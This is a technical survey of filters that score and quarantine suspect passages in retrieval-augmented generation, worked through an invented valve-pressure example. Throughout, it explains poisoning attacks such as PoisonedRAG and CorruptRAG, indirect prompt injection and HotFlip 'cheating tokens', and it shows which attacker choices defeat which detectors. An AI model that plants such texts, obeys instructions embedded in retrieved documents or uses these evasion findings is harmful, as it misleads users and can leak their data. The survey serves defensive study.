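# Quarantining suspect documents in retrieval-augmented generation: anomaly scores, exclusion decisions and what is lost

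## Retrieval, poisoned documents and what quarantine means

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program fetches documents relevant to a question and a language model writes the answer from them. Developers use it because a model on its own can draw only on its training data and sometimes produces made-up facts. Fetching documents helps with both problems, but it also gives whoever wrote the documents some control over the answer. Someone who can edit a wiki page or upload a file to a company drive may be able to plant a poisoned document, a text that makes the system answer wrongly.

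One defence gives each document an anomaly score, a measure of how unusual it is, and withholds high-scoring documents from the model. Security teams have long handled suspicious files in a similar way, which they call quarantine. How well quarantine works in a RAG system depends on how the system picks its documents and what happens to a document after a filter flags it.

### From question to answer

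Suppose an engineer asks her company's assistant for the maximum working pressure of a certain valve. The assistant searches a corpus, the full set of documents available to it. Long documents are usually stored in pieces. In *PoisonedRAG*, for example, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) built a test chatbot on Wikipedia and cut the articles into about 21 million passages of 100 words each.

Before any question arrives, an embedding model converts every passage into an embedding, a list of numbers (often several hundred) that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together. The engineer's question gets an embedding too. The system compares it with each passage's embedding, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them, and takes the *k* most similar passages as the candidate set. The number *k* is small, often five or ten.

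In a plain RAG system, the candidate set goes straight into the prompt, along with the question and a request to answer from the passages. The context is the text the model reads. A filter between search and the model can make the context differ from the candidate set. For example, search may return ten passages and the filter may pass only eight.

The retriever selects passages by their similarity to the question, regardless of their truth, authorship or date. An outdated manual resembles the question about as closely as its replacement does, and a forgery can too.

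### How a planted document does harm

A poisoned document can present a falsehood as evidence. Zou and colleagues give the example of asking who runs OpenAI when a planted text reports that Tim Cook has taken the job. A model that answers from this text gives a wrong answer even though it is working as its developers intended.

A document can also carry instructions addressed to the model instead of to a human reader, such as an order to ignore the user's request and print a given sentence. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces this weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel, a flaw similar to the one behind decades of attacks on databases. It calls instructions that arrive in outside material "indirect prompt injection". Besides causing a wrong answer, an injected instruction may get the system to pass a user's private information to a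 third party.

Falsehoods and instructions call for different detectors, because an order addressed to a machine looks out of place in a valve manual and a false number does not. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *CleanBase* that general-purpose injection detectors become much less effective when attackers reword the instruction or leave it out. Jin and colleagues classify both kinds of document as prompt injection, while Zou and colleagues present their own attack as corrupted knowledge and treat injected instructions as a competing method. A detection rate for "prompt injection" therefore may or may not cover plain false statements.

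PoisonedRAG, an attack published by Zou's group, has become the standard test of defences. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences, most of which use this attack or a close variant. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then writes texts that the search will return for that question and that will make a model give the false answer. The attacker cannot see the corpus or the model and, in the stricter of two settings, cannot query the search component. In that setting, the attack success rate (the share of attacked questions for which the system gave the attacker's answer) was 97%, with five planted texts per question among 2,681,468 genuine ones from the Natural Questions benchmark.

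The 97% figure comes from a test with 100 short factual questions, five retrieved passages per question, and PaLM 2 as the answering model. Seven other models gave between 88% and 97%, and all eight are now several generations old. The set-up also favours the attacker. Five texts were planted for each question and made up about 96% of the passages retrieved, so the retrieved text contained hardly any contrary evidence. When Zou and colleagues had the system retrieve 50 passages instead, the attack's success rate on a second benchmark, HotpotQA, fell from 99% to 41%, which is still high when at most five of the 50 passages are planted. Clean accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly when nothing is poisoned, was only 70% on Natural Questions, so the 97% includes some questions that the system already got wrong.

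It is also unclear what should count as a successful attack. Zou and colleagues count any output that contains the attacker's answer, which includes replies that name the answer in order to reject it. Their manual check gave similar figures, though somewhat lower for GPT-4 (92% instead of 97%). Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, found a much wider gap when they planted one passage per question instead of five. On 100 HotpotQA questions, the false answer appeared in 60 outputs, but a second model used as a judge classified only 35 as endorsing it and nine more as unclear.

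For anomaly detection, one of the comparison runs in *PoisonedRAG* seems to me more telling than the headline.

Zou and colleagues also planted false passages without adding any text to help the search find them. These produced the attacker's answer on 69% of the Natural Questions items and all of the HotpotQA items. So a poisoned document can be an ordinarily worded paragraph that happens to be false. An operator wouldn't notice the attack from the system's general quality either, because the system retrieved the planted texts for 0.3% of 1,000 unrelated questions and they changed none of the answers.

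Later attacks need fewer texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents CorruptRAG, which plants a single text per question and outperforms earlier attacks in the paper's experiments. Kumar and Sahaym point out that CorruptRAG's texts present the false answer as a correction supported by the latest data, and that another attack adds timestamps and signs of authority.

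### Ten passages about a valve

The engineer's question can now serve as a test case, with all details invented. The system retrieves ten passages. Eight come from manuals and training notes and give a limit of 40 bar, the value in force for years. The right answer, 30 bar, is in a recent bulletin in which the manufacturer lowers the limit after finding cracks in tests. The last passage is from a page planted by an attacker, which gives 60 bar and is also labelled an update.

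Two passages depart from the rest, and one of them is the only passage of the ten with the correct value.

### What quarantine means

*Quarantine Suspicious Files* (2025), a guidance sheet from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes quarantine for ordinary files. The security team moves a suspicious file to a restricted location, logs its origin and the flags it raised, and analyses it. A file that proves benign can go back. If the analysis is inconclusive, someone weighs the risk of deleting the file against the risk of releasing it. A NIST definition in the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* covers only "files containing malware", which implies that the malware has already been identified. CISA's version suits documents better, because nobody yet knows whether a newly flagged document is poisoned.

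In RAG, quarantine means keeping a flagged document out of the model's context but storing it so that someone can review it and possibly release it for later use.

Quarantining a document with no way to restore it amounts to deleting it. CleanBase, the method from Jin and colleagues, deletes whatever it flags before the system goes into use. Jin and colleagues argue that mistaken removals do little harm where several documents hold the same knowledge. In the valve case, that argument applies to the eight manuals but not to the bulletin, because there is only one copy of it.

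Down-ranking moves a document lower in the search results but leaves it eligible, so the model still reads it if *k* is large or few other documents rank well. With a warning label, the model reads the document along with a note that it may be unreliable. Refusal withholds the whole answer. Some detectors that Dahal and Xiong tested make the system abstain when the score for the retrieved passages exceeds a threshold. The engineer would then get no figure, even though the candidate set included the bulletin.

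Research prototypes tend to concentrate on keeping documents out. Kumar and Sahaym describe a gate that can pass, escalate or block a document. Only passed documents reach the model, and each escalation adds the work of a review. Escalation comes close to quarantine, but none of their main results involves an escalation. Those results measure how often the gate stops the wrong document, but not how soon a reviewer would let it back in.

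Review is also harder for documents than for files. An analyst can run a suspicious program in a sealed environment and watch what it does. A bulletin about a valve can't be tested this way, so the reviewer has to find out whether the limit really changed, perhaps by calling the manufacturer.

### When to screen, and what to compare

A filter can screen documents when they enter the corpus or when a search returns them. Screening at entry doesn't delay answers, which is one of the main arguments Jin and colleagues give for it. But it happens before anyone has asked a question, so the planted valve page is one page among millions and may not stand out until somebody asks about the valve and the search returns it alongside nine passages on the same subject. Screening at retrieval can use that comparison but has to be repeated for every question. Kumar and Sahaym timed a range of filters on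 a desktop processor and got averages from under half a millisecond to over seven seconds per question.

The timing of a quarantine also affects its scope. Quarantining a document when it enters the collection keeps it out of every answer, but quarantining it at retrieval may exclude it for one question and leave it available for the next, unless the system records the flag.

The base rate, the share of poisoned documents among all those screened, depends on whether the filter runs at entry or at retrieval. In the Natural Questions experiment of Zou and colleagues, 500 planted texts made up about 0.02% of the corpus a filter at entry would have screened, but about 96% of the candidate sets a filter at retrieval would have screened for the attacked questions.

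Designers also have to choose whether to judge each document alone or against others. A filter that checks documents one at a time can miss harm that arises only when they are combined. Dahal and Xiong built a case in which an injected passage leads to the false answer only when the model combines it with genuine passages from the corpus.

Comparing documents gives a filter more evidence, but some designers treat agreement as suspicious and others treat it as a sign of reliability. CleanBase searches the corpus for groups of at least three unusually similar documents, because attackers often plant several similar texts for one question. It would miss the single planted valve page, and it might flag some of the eight manuals if their wording is close enough. Another filter, which Kumar and Sahaym include in their comparison, looks for contradictions and keeps the largest group of passages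 that don't contradict one another. Here that group would be the eight manuals, so the filter would remove both the planted page and the bulletin.

### Counting the errors

A flag can be right or wrong, and so can the absence of one:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned document | Hit | Miss |
| Legitimate document | False alarm | Correct pass |

The usual error measures are ratios of these counts.

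- False-positive rate, the share of legitimate documents that the filter flags: false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct passes).
- Miss rate, the share of poisoned documents that it fails to flag: misses ÷ (misses + hits).
- Precision, the share of flagged documents that are in fact poisoned: hits ÷ (hits + false alarms).

Zou and colleagues define precision as the share of retrieved texts that are malicious, so their precision figures describe the attack, not a filter.

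Suppose a filter flags both of the dissenting valve passages. That makes one hit, one false alarm and eight passages correctly let through. The miss rate is zero, the false-positive rate is one in nine (11%), and precision is 50%.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If a filter screened the Natural Questions corpus at entry, caught all 500 planted texts and wrongly flagged just 1% of the genuine ones, it would raise about 26,800 false alarms. Its precision would be below 2%, and reviewers would open more than fifty legitimate documents for every planted one.

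All of these figures also change with the threshold, the score above which the filter excludes a document. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a particular threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned document scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Suppose the filter gives the bulletin the highest score, the planted page the next highest, and the manuals low ones. The planted page outranks eight of the nine legitimate passages, so the AUROC is 0.89. Although that is fairly high, any threshold that excludes the planted page also excludes the bulletin. A threshold between their scores excludes only the bulletin, for a miss rate of 100% and a precision of zero.

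None of these measures shows whether the answer is correct. If the filter excludes both dissenting passages, the attack fails and the attack success rate for this question is zero. But the assistant then reads eight manuals that all agree and tells the engineer the limit is 40 bar, which is 10 bar too high.

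## What anomaly scores measure

In the valve example, a filter gave the genuine bulletin a higher anomaly score than the forgery. Published methods calculate these scores in very different ways. Some use only the wording of a single passage, while others compare embeddings or estimate how strongly a passage affects the model's answer. Each method depends on a guess about how attackers write, so a malicious passage written differently may get an ordinary score.

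### Improbable wording

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. A language model works through the passage and, at each position, gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The score uses the probabilities of the tokens that actually follow:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens) )

T is the number of tokens in the passage. If every token had a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity would be 20. It is low for ordinary prose and very high for a string of unrelated words. Kumar and Sahaym tested a version that uses GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and leaves out the exponential. Leaving it out doesn't change how documents rank.

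A perplexity filter relies on planted texts containing strange wording. Some do, because the attacker has worded them so that the search will find them. HotFlip, a technique that several attacks use, replaces tokens one at a time with others that bring the passage's embedding closer to the question's, whether or not the result makes sense. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, call the resulting fragments "cheating tokens".

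A few cheating tokens may hardly change the average over a long passage. Kim and colleagues therefore test only the tokens that matter most to the search. Their method, gradient-based masked token probability (GMTP), has four steps:

1. For each token, calculate how sharply the passage's similarity to the question would change if the token's embedding changed slightly. This is the length of the gradient.
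2. Keep the tokens with above-average gradients, up to a maximum of ten.
3. Hide these tokens in turn and have BERT, a model trained to fill in blanks, estimate the probability of the original token.
4. Average the five lowest probabilities to get the "P-score".

A low P-score is suspicious because it means some of the words that helped the search find the passage don't fit the text around them.

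GMTP is better than perplexity at detecting attack texts that avoid obvious gibberish. The Adversarial Decoding attack uses a language model to pick tokens that read naturally and make the text more likely to be retrieved. In tests by Kim and colleagues with one retriever, perplexity filtering removed 21% to 62% of these texts, depending on the dataset, while GMTP removed all of them.

Both scores still depend on the text containing some unnatural tokens. The simpler version of PoisonedRAG, in which the attacker can't query the search component, doesn't use any. Its texts are the target question followed by fluent prose, and a GPT-2 threshold missed all of them when Kumar and Sahaym tested it on the Natural Questions set.

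According to Kumar and Sahaym, the RAGuard filter by Cheng and colleagues splits a passage in half, measures the gap in likelihood between the halves, and also checks the passage's similarity to the question. A text combined from two sources might show such a gap even if each half reads well.

Suppose the attacker makes the planted valve page by copying the manufacturer's bulletin and changing 30 bar to 60. The two texts differ in one token. Even if GPT-2 gave "60" a tenth of the probability of "30", the perplexity of a 130-token passage would rise by only about 1.8%, ignoring any small effect on later tokens. GMTP would probably select words such as "valve" and "pressure", which appear in the same places in both texts. The bulletin and the forgery would therefore get almost the same score, and since both read like normal technical prose, a filter would admit them along with the eight manuals.

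### Distance from known clean documents

A filter can also compare a document with documents that the operator already trusts. Plain distance between embeddings is a crude way to do this, because genuine documents vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. The Mahalanobis distance allows for the difference. Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, use its square as an anomaly score:

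s(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the document's embedding, μ is the average embedding of the trusted documents, and the matrix Σ describes how widely the trusted documents vary in each direction. If their standard deviation in one direction is 2, being two units from the average in that direction adds 1 to a document's score. If the standard deviation were 0.5, the same distance would add 16.

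The trusted documents form what Xian and colleagues call an anchor set: clean documents associated with the questions that the operator wants to protect. An anchor set may contain fewer documents than an embedding has numbers, which makes the matrix unstable or impossible to invert. Xian and colleagues get round this by blending the observed matrix, S, with one that treats all directions alike:

Σ = (1 − β)S + β(tr(S)/d)I

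The term tr(S)/d is the average variance over the d dimensions of the embedding, I is the identity matrix, and β lies between 0 and 1. A larger β brings the score closer to plain distance.

The case for this score comes from the attack that Xian and colleagues studied. Their attacker takes a medical question, appends almost anything to it, such as a fictitious patient's personal details, and places the result in the corpus. They found that the appended text moved the embedding roughly at right angles to the question's embedding, with average angles between 92° and 99°. Under the similarity measure they used, such a shift barely reduces similarity, so the planted document stays about as similar to the question as the question is to itself.

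Genuine documents were much further from the question. With Contriever, a widely used retriever, their average angle to the question was about 70°. Xian and colleagues reason that a planted document close to the question must therefore be nearly perpendicular to the genuine ones, and so should stand out.

That explanation is imprecise. With MedCPT, a retriever for biomedical text, the average angles between questions and genuine documents were only 41° to 53°, far from perpendicular. Xian and colleagues nevertheless report near-perfect detection in almost all their tests, so the score may also reflect some other difference. They suspect that a simpler score, the length of the embedding vector, reflected document length. It worked with Contriever, which gives longer documents longer vectors, but generally not with the other retrievers.

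The Directional Relative Shift (DRS) score also starts from the spread of clean documents. The Mahalanobis score adds up departures in every direction, whereas DRS, as Kumar and Sahaym describe it, measures the shift along the directions in which clean documents vary least, so even a small shift is notable. The method works if the changes that make a planted text easy to retrieve also shift it in those directions.

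Both scores depend on what the trusted documents cover. If the operator collected them before the manufacturer found cracks in the valve, none would discuss the tests or the lower limit. The bulletin might then score high just because its subject is new.

### Distance from the other retrieved passages

A filter that compares the retrieved passages with one another doesn't need a trusted collection. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures how far each passage departs from the majority. It doesn't compare ordinary embeddings, because passages about the same valve may have similar embeddings even if they give different limits.

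The method runs a separate language model, the surrogate, on the question alone and then on the question with each passage in turn. Each time, it records the surrogate's hidden state, a long list of numbers inside the model, at the point where the surrogate would begin to answer. A passage's shift is the state with that passage minus the state with the question alone, and it represents the passage's effect on the surrogate.

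Next, the method keeps only the dimensions that respond strongly to at least one passage and caps any unusually large shifts. It also subtracts the average shift from each passage's shift, because Quan and colleagues take the average to represent the topic that all the passages share. The result is each passage's residual, z.

The method then finds the geometric median of the residuals, c, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A few extreme points can drag an average a long way, but the geometric median stays near the majority as long as the extreme points make up less than half. Two distances go into the score:

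- The anchor distance is 1 − cos(z, c). It is 0 if a passage's residual points in the same direction as the median and 2 if it points the opposite way.
- The local distance is the average of the same measure between a passage and its nearest neighbours, of which there are four when the search returns ten passages. It can catch a passage that points roughly towards the median but has little support close by.

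The final score, called the consensus distance, is a weighted average:

consensus distance = (1 − λ) × anchor distance + λ × local distance

The method calculates the weight λ separately for each question, so that whichever distance varies more across the passages counts for more.

Quan and colleagues prove that their filter can recover a context with no planted passages if those passages make up less than half of the candidate set, the genuine passages agree closely, and every planted passage lies some minimum distance from every genuine one. They also assume that the attacker has no access to the surrogate.

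The paper says that the minimum distance is a condition of the proof, and that some false documents may not meet it. Elsewhere it makes a stronger claim, that asserting something false leaves a geometric trace that rewording can't erase. The formula doesn't support this claim, because it measures disagreement with the other passages, not which side is right.

In the paper's example, the passages that disagree with the rest are also the false ones. The question is which group sang "Stairway to Heaven", and two of the ten retrieved passages are planted. The answer was settled decades ago, so the genuine passages should agree on it.

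The eight valve manuals also agree with each other, but the limit they give is out of date. Suppose for simplicity that the manuals produce identical shifts, and that the bulletin and the planted page produce shifts of the same length as the manuals', at right angles to them and to each other. The geometric median then equals the manuals' shift, so each manual scores 0. The bulletin and the planted page each have an anchor distance of 1.81 and a local distance of 1.53, which combine into a score of 1.68.

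No threshold can then exclude the forgery and keep the correction. Real shifts would be less symmetrical, so one of the two might score somewhat higher, but the formula doesn't favour the true one. For example, the bulletin might score lower if it mentioned the old 40 bar limit, but the attacker could mention it too.

The result also reverses if the attacker's passages become the majority, as they did in the Natural Questions experiment by Zou and colleagues. Those passages would then form the consensus, and any remaining genuine passage would be the outlier.

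### Too much similarity among documents

When an attack plants several texts for one question, they all have to resemble the question and support the same false answer, and often the same language model has written them from the same prompt. Genuine documents come from many authors with different purposes. Several filters therefore treat unusually close agreement between texts as a warning sign.

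*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) first sorts the retrieved passages into two groups using *k*-means clustering. This method places two centre points among the passages' embeddings and assigns each passage to the nearer one. It then moves each centre to the average of its group's embeddings and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. *TrustRAG* treats a tightly packed group as suspicious.

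A second check uses ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap by the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing for gaps. Zhou and colleagues found that planted texts overlapped more with each other than with genuine texts. The check keeps the filter from throwing out genuine passages that share a group with a single planted one.

A lone planted passage therefore survives the first stage by design. In the second stage, the language model generates what it can about the question from its training alone, compares this with the retrieved passages, and sets aside material that conflicts. That could help with a question about who runs OpenAI. For the valve, any figure the model generated from its training would probably be the old one, since manuals had given it for years.

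RAGDefender also clusters the retrieved passages, using Ward's method, which repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the spread within groups. According to Kumar and Sahaym, its signals are cluster size, the distinctive terms in the passages, and how concentrated the passages are. It estimates how many passages were planted, then removes the passages that lie closest together, up to that number.

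Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, give a full formula for the suspiciousness of a group. Their system first retrieves twice as many passages as usual and drops near-duplicates, keeping the copy that ranks higher. To decide how close passages must be to form a group, it finds each passage's distance to its nearest neighbour and sorts these distances from smallest to largest. The midpoint of the widest gap in the sorted list becomes the cut-off for grouping. If this cut-off is above a preset cap, the system doesn't group the passages at all. Each group of at least three passages then gets a score:

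suspiciousness = cos(question, centre) × log(size + 1) × 1/(average distance from the centre)

The published formula also adds a tiny constant to the average distance to avoid dividing by zero. A group scores high if it is relevant to the question, large, and compact. GuardRAG removes the group with the highest score and passes everything else to the model.

Jiao and colleagues checked whether planted texts bunch together in 900 cases covering three attacks and three datasets. The planted texts lay closer to one another than to the genuine texts in 896 cases, and in 862 the clustering step put all the retrieved planted texts into a single group. These results are strong evidence about attacks that plant several coordinated texts, but they don't show how often genuine documents bunch together in, say, a company's collection of manuals.

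CleanBase applies the same idea to a whole corpus before anyone asks a question. Jin and colleagues link each document to its most similar neighbours, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Many of these links join ordinary documents on related subjects, so the method keeps only links whose similarity exceeds the mean of a sample of links by a chosen number of standard deviations. It then flags every clique, meaning a set of three or more documents that are all linked to one another.

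Whether attackers have to leave this clue is open to dispute. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *BiRD* that they do, because each planted text must move close to the question with only limited changes, so the texts approach it by similar routes and end up near one another. Jin and colleagues argue more practically that an attacker can evade CleanBase by using fewer texts or making them less alike, but that this makes the attack less effective. Attack success did fall in their tests of such evasions. CorruptRAG is a strong counterexample because it succeeds with only one planted text per question, which has no others to resemble.

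### Opposite verdicts on the same passages

RAGSentinel treats passages as suspicious when they are far from the rest of the group, while GuardRAG does so when they are close to one another. Given the same ten valve passages, one method can remove the passages that the other keeps.

Suppose the ten passages are GuardRAG's expanded set and the attacker has worded the planted page differently from the bulletin. Each manual is 0.3 from every other manual, while the bulletin and the planted page are each 0.5 from their nearest neighbours. The widest gap is between 0.3 and 0.5, so the cut-off is 0.4. If that is under the cap, the eight manuals form one group, and the bulletin and the planted page each stand alone.

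The manuals' group has a relevance of 0.8 and an average distance from the centre of about 0.2, so it scores 0.8 × log 9 ÷ 0.2, or roughly 8.8. The bulletin and the planted page get no score because neither belongs to a group of three. GuardRAG therefore removes all eight manuals and keeps the two passages that RAGSentinel ranked as most suspicious. The model then has to choose between 30 and 60 bar, with one passage supporting each.

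If the attacker had copied the bulletin and changed only the number, the two embeddings might be similar enough to count as duplicates. GuardRAG would then drop whichever ranked lower in the search, which could easily be the genuine one.

GuardRAG does much better on the attack it was built for. Five planted pages with a relevance of 0.9 and an average distance from their centre of 0.1 would score about 16. If they appeared beside the manuals, GuardRAG would remove them and keep the manuals.

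The better method for a question therefore depends on how many passages the attacker has got into the candidate set. With ten passages, one or two planted texts are too few for GuardRAG to treat as a separate group, but RAGSentinel's condition of an honest majority can still hold. Three or four are within the range of both methods. Five or more break RAGSentinel's condition and suit GuardRAG. The operator doesn't know the number in advance, and running both filters wouldn't necessarily solve this. On the valve passages, one filter would remove the eight manuals and the other would remove the remaining two, leaving the model with no passages.

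### Unusual influence on the answer or the search

A planted passage has to change the model's answer to do harm, so some methods try to measure that influence directly. *Through the Stealth Lens* (Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues, 2026) uses attention weights, which control how much information a language model takes from each part of its input as it produces each word of an answer. If one planted passage has overridden nine genuine ones, Choudhary and colleagues expect the model to have drawn on it unusually heavily.

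The Normalized Passage Attention Score averages attention weights across all the model's layers and attention heads, the parallel units that calculate attention within a layer. It then adds up the attention that the most heavily weighted tokens in each passage receive from the whole answer, and divides that sum by the total for all passages to get each passage's share. With ten passages, an even split would be 10% each. The attention-variance filter measures how unevenly attention is distributed among the passages and removes those with abnormally high scores.

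This requires access to a model's internals. When the system uses a closed model, the filter can run an open one on the same passages and use its attention weights as a substitute. Choudhary and colleagues claim only that attention is a useful proxy that takes little compute, not that it shows what caused an answer. The attacks they designed to hide the signal succeeded up to 35% of the time.

Choudhary and colleagues also explicitly assume that the attacker controls less than half of the retrieved passages and is trying to change the content of the answer rather than, say, its style. They assume that the genuine passages agree on the right answer and that at least two support it, so removing one by mistake doesn't lose the answer. The valve question doesn't meet this last assumption, because only the bulletin gives 30 bar. If the model answered correctly, it would probably have drawn heavily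 on the bulletin, and the filter might remove the bulletin for that reason.

*RAGuard* (2026), unrelated to the Cheng group's filter of the same name, describes a more direct test called the Zero-Knowledge Inference Patch. The system writes an answer from all the retrieved passages, then writes it again with each passage left out in turn. It flags a passage if removing it substantially changes the answer's meaning or makes the model less uncertain. For ten passages, the system must write eleven answers, so the test takes far more computation than reading attention weights.

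In the valve case, which document the system flagged would depend on the model's first answer. If that answer was 60 bar, removing the planted page would probably change it, and the system would flag the page. If it was 30 bar, the system would probably flag the bulletin for the same reason. Removing one of the eight manuals would probably make little difference in either case. An attacker could evade this check by planting two pages with the same false figure, because the second would still support the answer when the first was removed.

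BiRD measures influence on the search instead of on the answer. Gao and colleagues first retrieve 20 documents for the question. They then use each of these documents as a query in its own right and compare the resulting list with the original one. The comparison uses Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which is 1 when two lists put their shared documents in the same order, around 0 when the orders are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The score combines this with the document's similarity to the question:

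S = similarity to the question ÷ (1 − ρ)

A document with a similarity of 0.8 scores 0.8 when ρ is 0, 1.6 when ρ is 0.5, and 8 when ρ is 0.9. The division exaggerates differences between high values of ρ, and the published formula has no finite value when the two lists agree perfectly.

Gao and colleagues chose this measure after seeing that planted documents tended to retrieve one another, in much the same order as the question had retrieved them. They saw this in small test collections with 20 relevant genuine documents and five planted ones for each question. BiRD therefore depends largely on the same bunching that GuardRAG and CleanBase look for, but detects it through rankings. On Natural Questions, attack success fell to 16% with the combined score, compared with 53% with similarity alone and 44% with ranking agreement alone. The researchers picked the thresholds for the three versions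 by hand, so part of the difference may come from the thresholds.

However, a document can get a high BiRD score without other forgeries in the collection. If its embedding is very close to the question's, searching with the document will return nearly the same list as searching with the question. A lone forgery that opens by repeating the question could therefore score high, and so could the manufacturer's own FAQ page if it has the engineer's question as a heading.

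## Where outlier status and malice come apart

Network security faced this problem long before anyone planted documents for language models to read. Some intrusion detectors learn what normal traffic looks like and raise an alert when traffic departs from it. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why organisations so rarely relied on such detectors, although researchers had published a great many. Part of their answer was that the detectors flag unusual traffic, but the person reading the alert needs to know whether it is an attack. A burst of outgoing traffic at 3 a.m., for example, could come from a new backup schedule or from a thief copying a database. Sommer and Paxson also stressed that legitimate traffic varies greatly, so unusual events often occur when nobody means harm.

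Anomaly scores for documents leave the same gap between "unusual" and "hostile". The argument for excluding outliers tries to bridge it:

1. Poisoned documents differ measurably from other documents.
2. Legitimate documents rarely differ in the same way.
3. Therefore, a document that differs in this way is probably malicious.

Both premises are about rates. For the first to hold, the filter must have a high hit rate, meaning that it flags a large share of the poisoned documents. For the second, it must have a low false-positive rate. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, which determines how much a flag should change the odds that a document is poisoned:

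odds after a flag = odds before screening × (hit rate ÷ false-positive rate)

A flag is strong evidence of poisoning when the ratio is 90 and no evidence when it is 1. If the ratio is below 1, a flagged document is less likely to be poisoned than one picked at random. One published filter has a ratio below 1 in one of its own tests.

### One planted passage or five

Dahal and Xiong ran six detectors on the same 100 questions from each of two benchmarks, once with one planted passage per question and once with five. These detectors judge the five retrieved passages as a set, and the system declines to answer if the set looks too unusual. Two of them use the passages' search similarity scores, with one responding to a gap between the scores and the other to their spread. Dahal and Xiong set the thresholds on 500 clean questions, aiming for false alarms on 1% of clean sets, and didn't adjust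 them for the number of planted passages.

| Benchmark | Detector | Caught with one planted passage | Caught with five |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Score gap | 59 of 60 | 0 of 96 |
| HotpotQA | Score spread | 59 of 60 | 0 of 96 |
| Natural Questions | Score gap | 32 of 64 | 1 of 92 |
| Natural Questions | Score spread | 36 of 64 | 1 of 92 |

The table counts answers that contained the attacker's wording, which somewhat overstates the attack's success. On HotpotQA, 14 of the 60 answers and 17 of the 96 came from questions where the model had already used that wording without any planted text. The 100 questions also share planted passages in groups of ten, so they aren't 100 independent trials. Neither problem comes close to explaining a fall from 59 to 0.

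The other passages in the set explain this result. A single planted passage appears alongside four genuine ones, and its higher similarity to the question creates a gap between its score and theirs. With five planted, every HotpotQA set consisted entirely of planted text. All five passages scored well, so there was no gap to detect.

Even when Dahal and Xiong loosened the threshold to allow false alarms on 20% of clean sets, no detector caught more than 4 of the 96. The AUROC of the gap and spread scores fell from 0.999 with one planted passage to 0.46 with five, slightly worse than guessing. Another detector, which uses the lowest similarity score in the set, rated practically every poisoned set as more normal than every clean one (AUROC 0.000).

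A perfectly wrong ranking means the poisoned sets differed from the clean ones, but in the opposite direction from the one the rule was designed to detect. Dahal and Xiong left the rule as it was, because reversing it after seeing the attack would have tuned the detector to that attack. A reversed rule would also raise false alarms, because it would flag any question that the corpus answers unusually well, which may include a question about a valve with eight manuals.

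The collapse also appeared when Dahal and Xiong changed the answering model or how the search measured similarity. They tested only the two ends of the range, so it's unclear how many planted passages the detectors can tolerate. A lone planted passage can also be hard to spot. In a separate test, they wrote passages meant to mislead only in combination with genuine ones. This attack rarely worked, producing the attacker's wording for 27 of 311 questions, but the gap detector caught only 10 of those. With a different retriever, no detector caught any of the 18 successful attacks.

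TrustRAG has the opposite weakness. Its first stage looks for passages that are too similar to one another. The table shows the F1 scores Zhou and colleagues report for that stage with different numbers of planted texts. F1 combines precision and the hit rate into one figure and is low if either is low. Scores are out of 100, with five passages retrieved per question and BGE as the embedding model.

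| Texts planted per question | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.0 | 5.0 | 9.7 |
| Two | 89.5 | 73.4 | 90.2 |
| Three | 96.9 | 84.1 | 95.6 |
| Four | 90.8 | 87.2 | 91.9 |
| Five | 98.1 | 94.2 | 99.6 |

With two other embedding models, F1 was between 2.4 and 6.5 when only one text was planted. Zhou and colleagues deliberately left single planted texts to the second stage.

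With a single planted text, the first stage removed about 14% of the genuine passages on Natural Questions. If the search retrieved every planted text, an F1 of 3.0 implies that the filter flagged only about 2% of them. The likelihood ratio is then roughly 0.2, so a flag was evidence that the passage was genuine. With two planted texts, the same calculation gives a hit rate of about 92%, a false-positive rate of 9% and a ratio of about 10.

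Both papers used PoisonedRAG texts, so the contrast isn't explained by one of them testing a harder attack. Poisoned texts were measurably different in most of these tests, but which measurement exposed them depended on how many the attacker chose to plant. Planting more texts can avoid the gap detector, and it also raised the number of HotpotQA answers with the attacker's wording from 60 to 96.

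### The same text in a different collection

Whether a document is an outlier also depends on the collection around it. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) ran nine attacks on each of two collections: 67,941 posts from a computer-security forum and 96,561 Wikipedia articles. The planted documents covered topics such as bypassing a login system or extracting data from a database. A detector that averages how rare a document's words are in the collection had a best F1 of 40 out of 100 on Wikipedia and 1 on the security forum. For a detector that measures distance from the collection's average embedding, the figures were 18 and 1.4.

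Thornton attributes the difference to vocabulary. Words like "bypass" and "injection" are uncommon in an encyclopaedia but ordinary on a security forum. If that's right, the word-rarity detector did well on Wikipedia because it flagged an unusual subject, and it would also have flagged a genuine article about database attacks.

These results are exploratory and some are inconsistent with each other, so I trust the explanation more than the size of the gap. Thornton also reports that the word-rarity detector caught two-thirds of the planted documents on the security forum with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which would mean about 68 false alarms and an F1 several times higher than 1.

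The thresholds Dahal and Xiong calculated vary similarly. For the same 1% target, the score gap had to exceed 0.43 on HotpotQA but only about 0.26 on Natural Questions. A gap of 0.3 would therefore be suspicious on Natural Questions but normal on HotpotQA.

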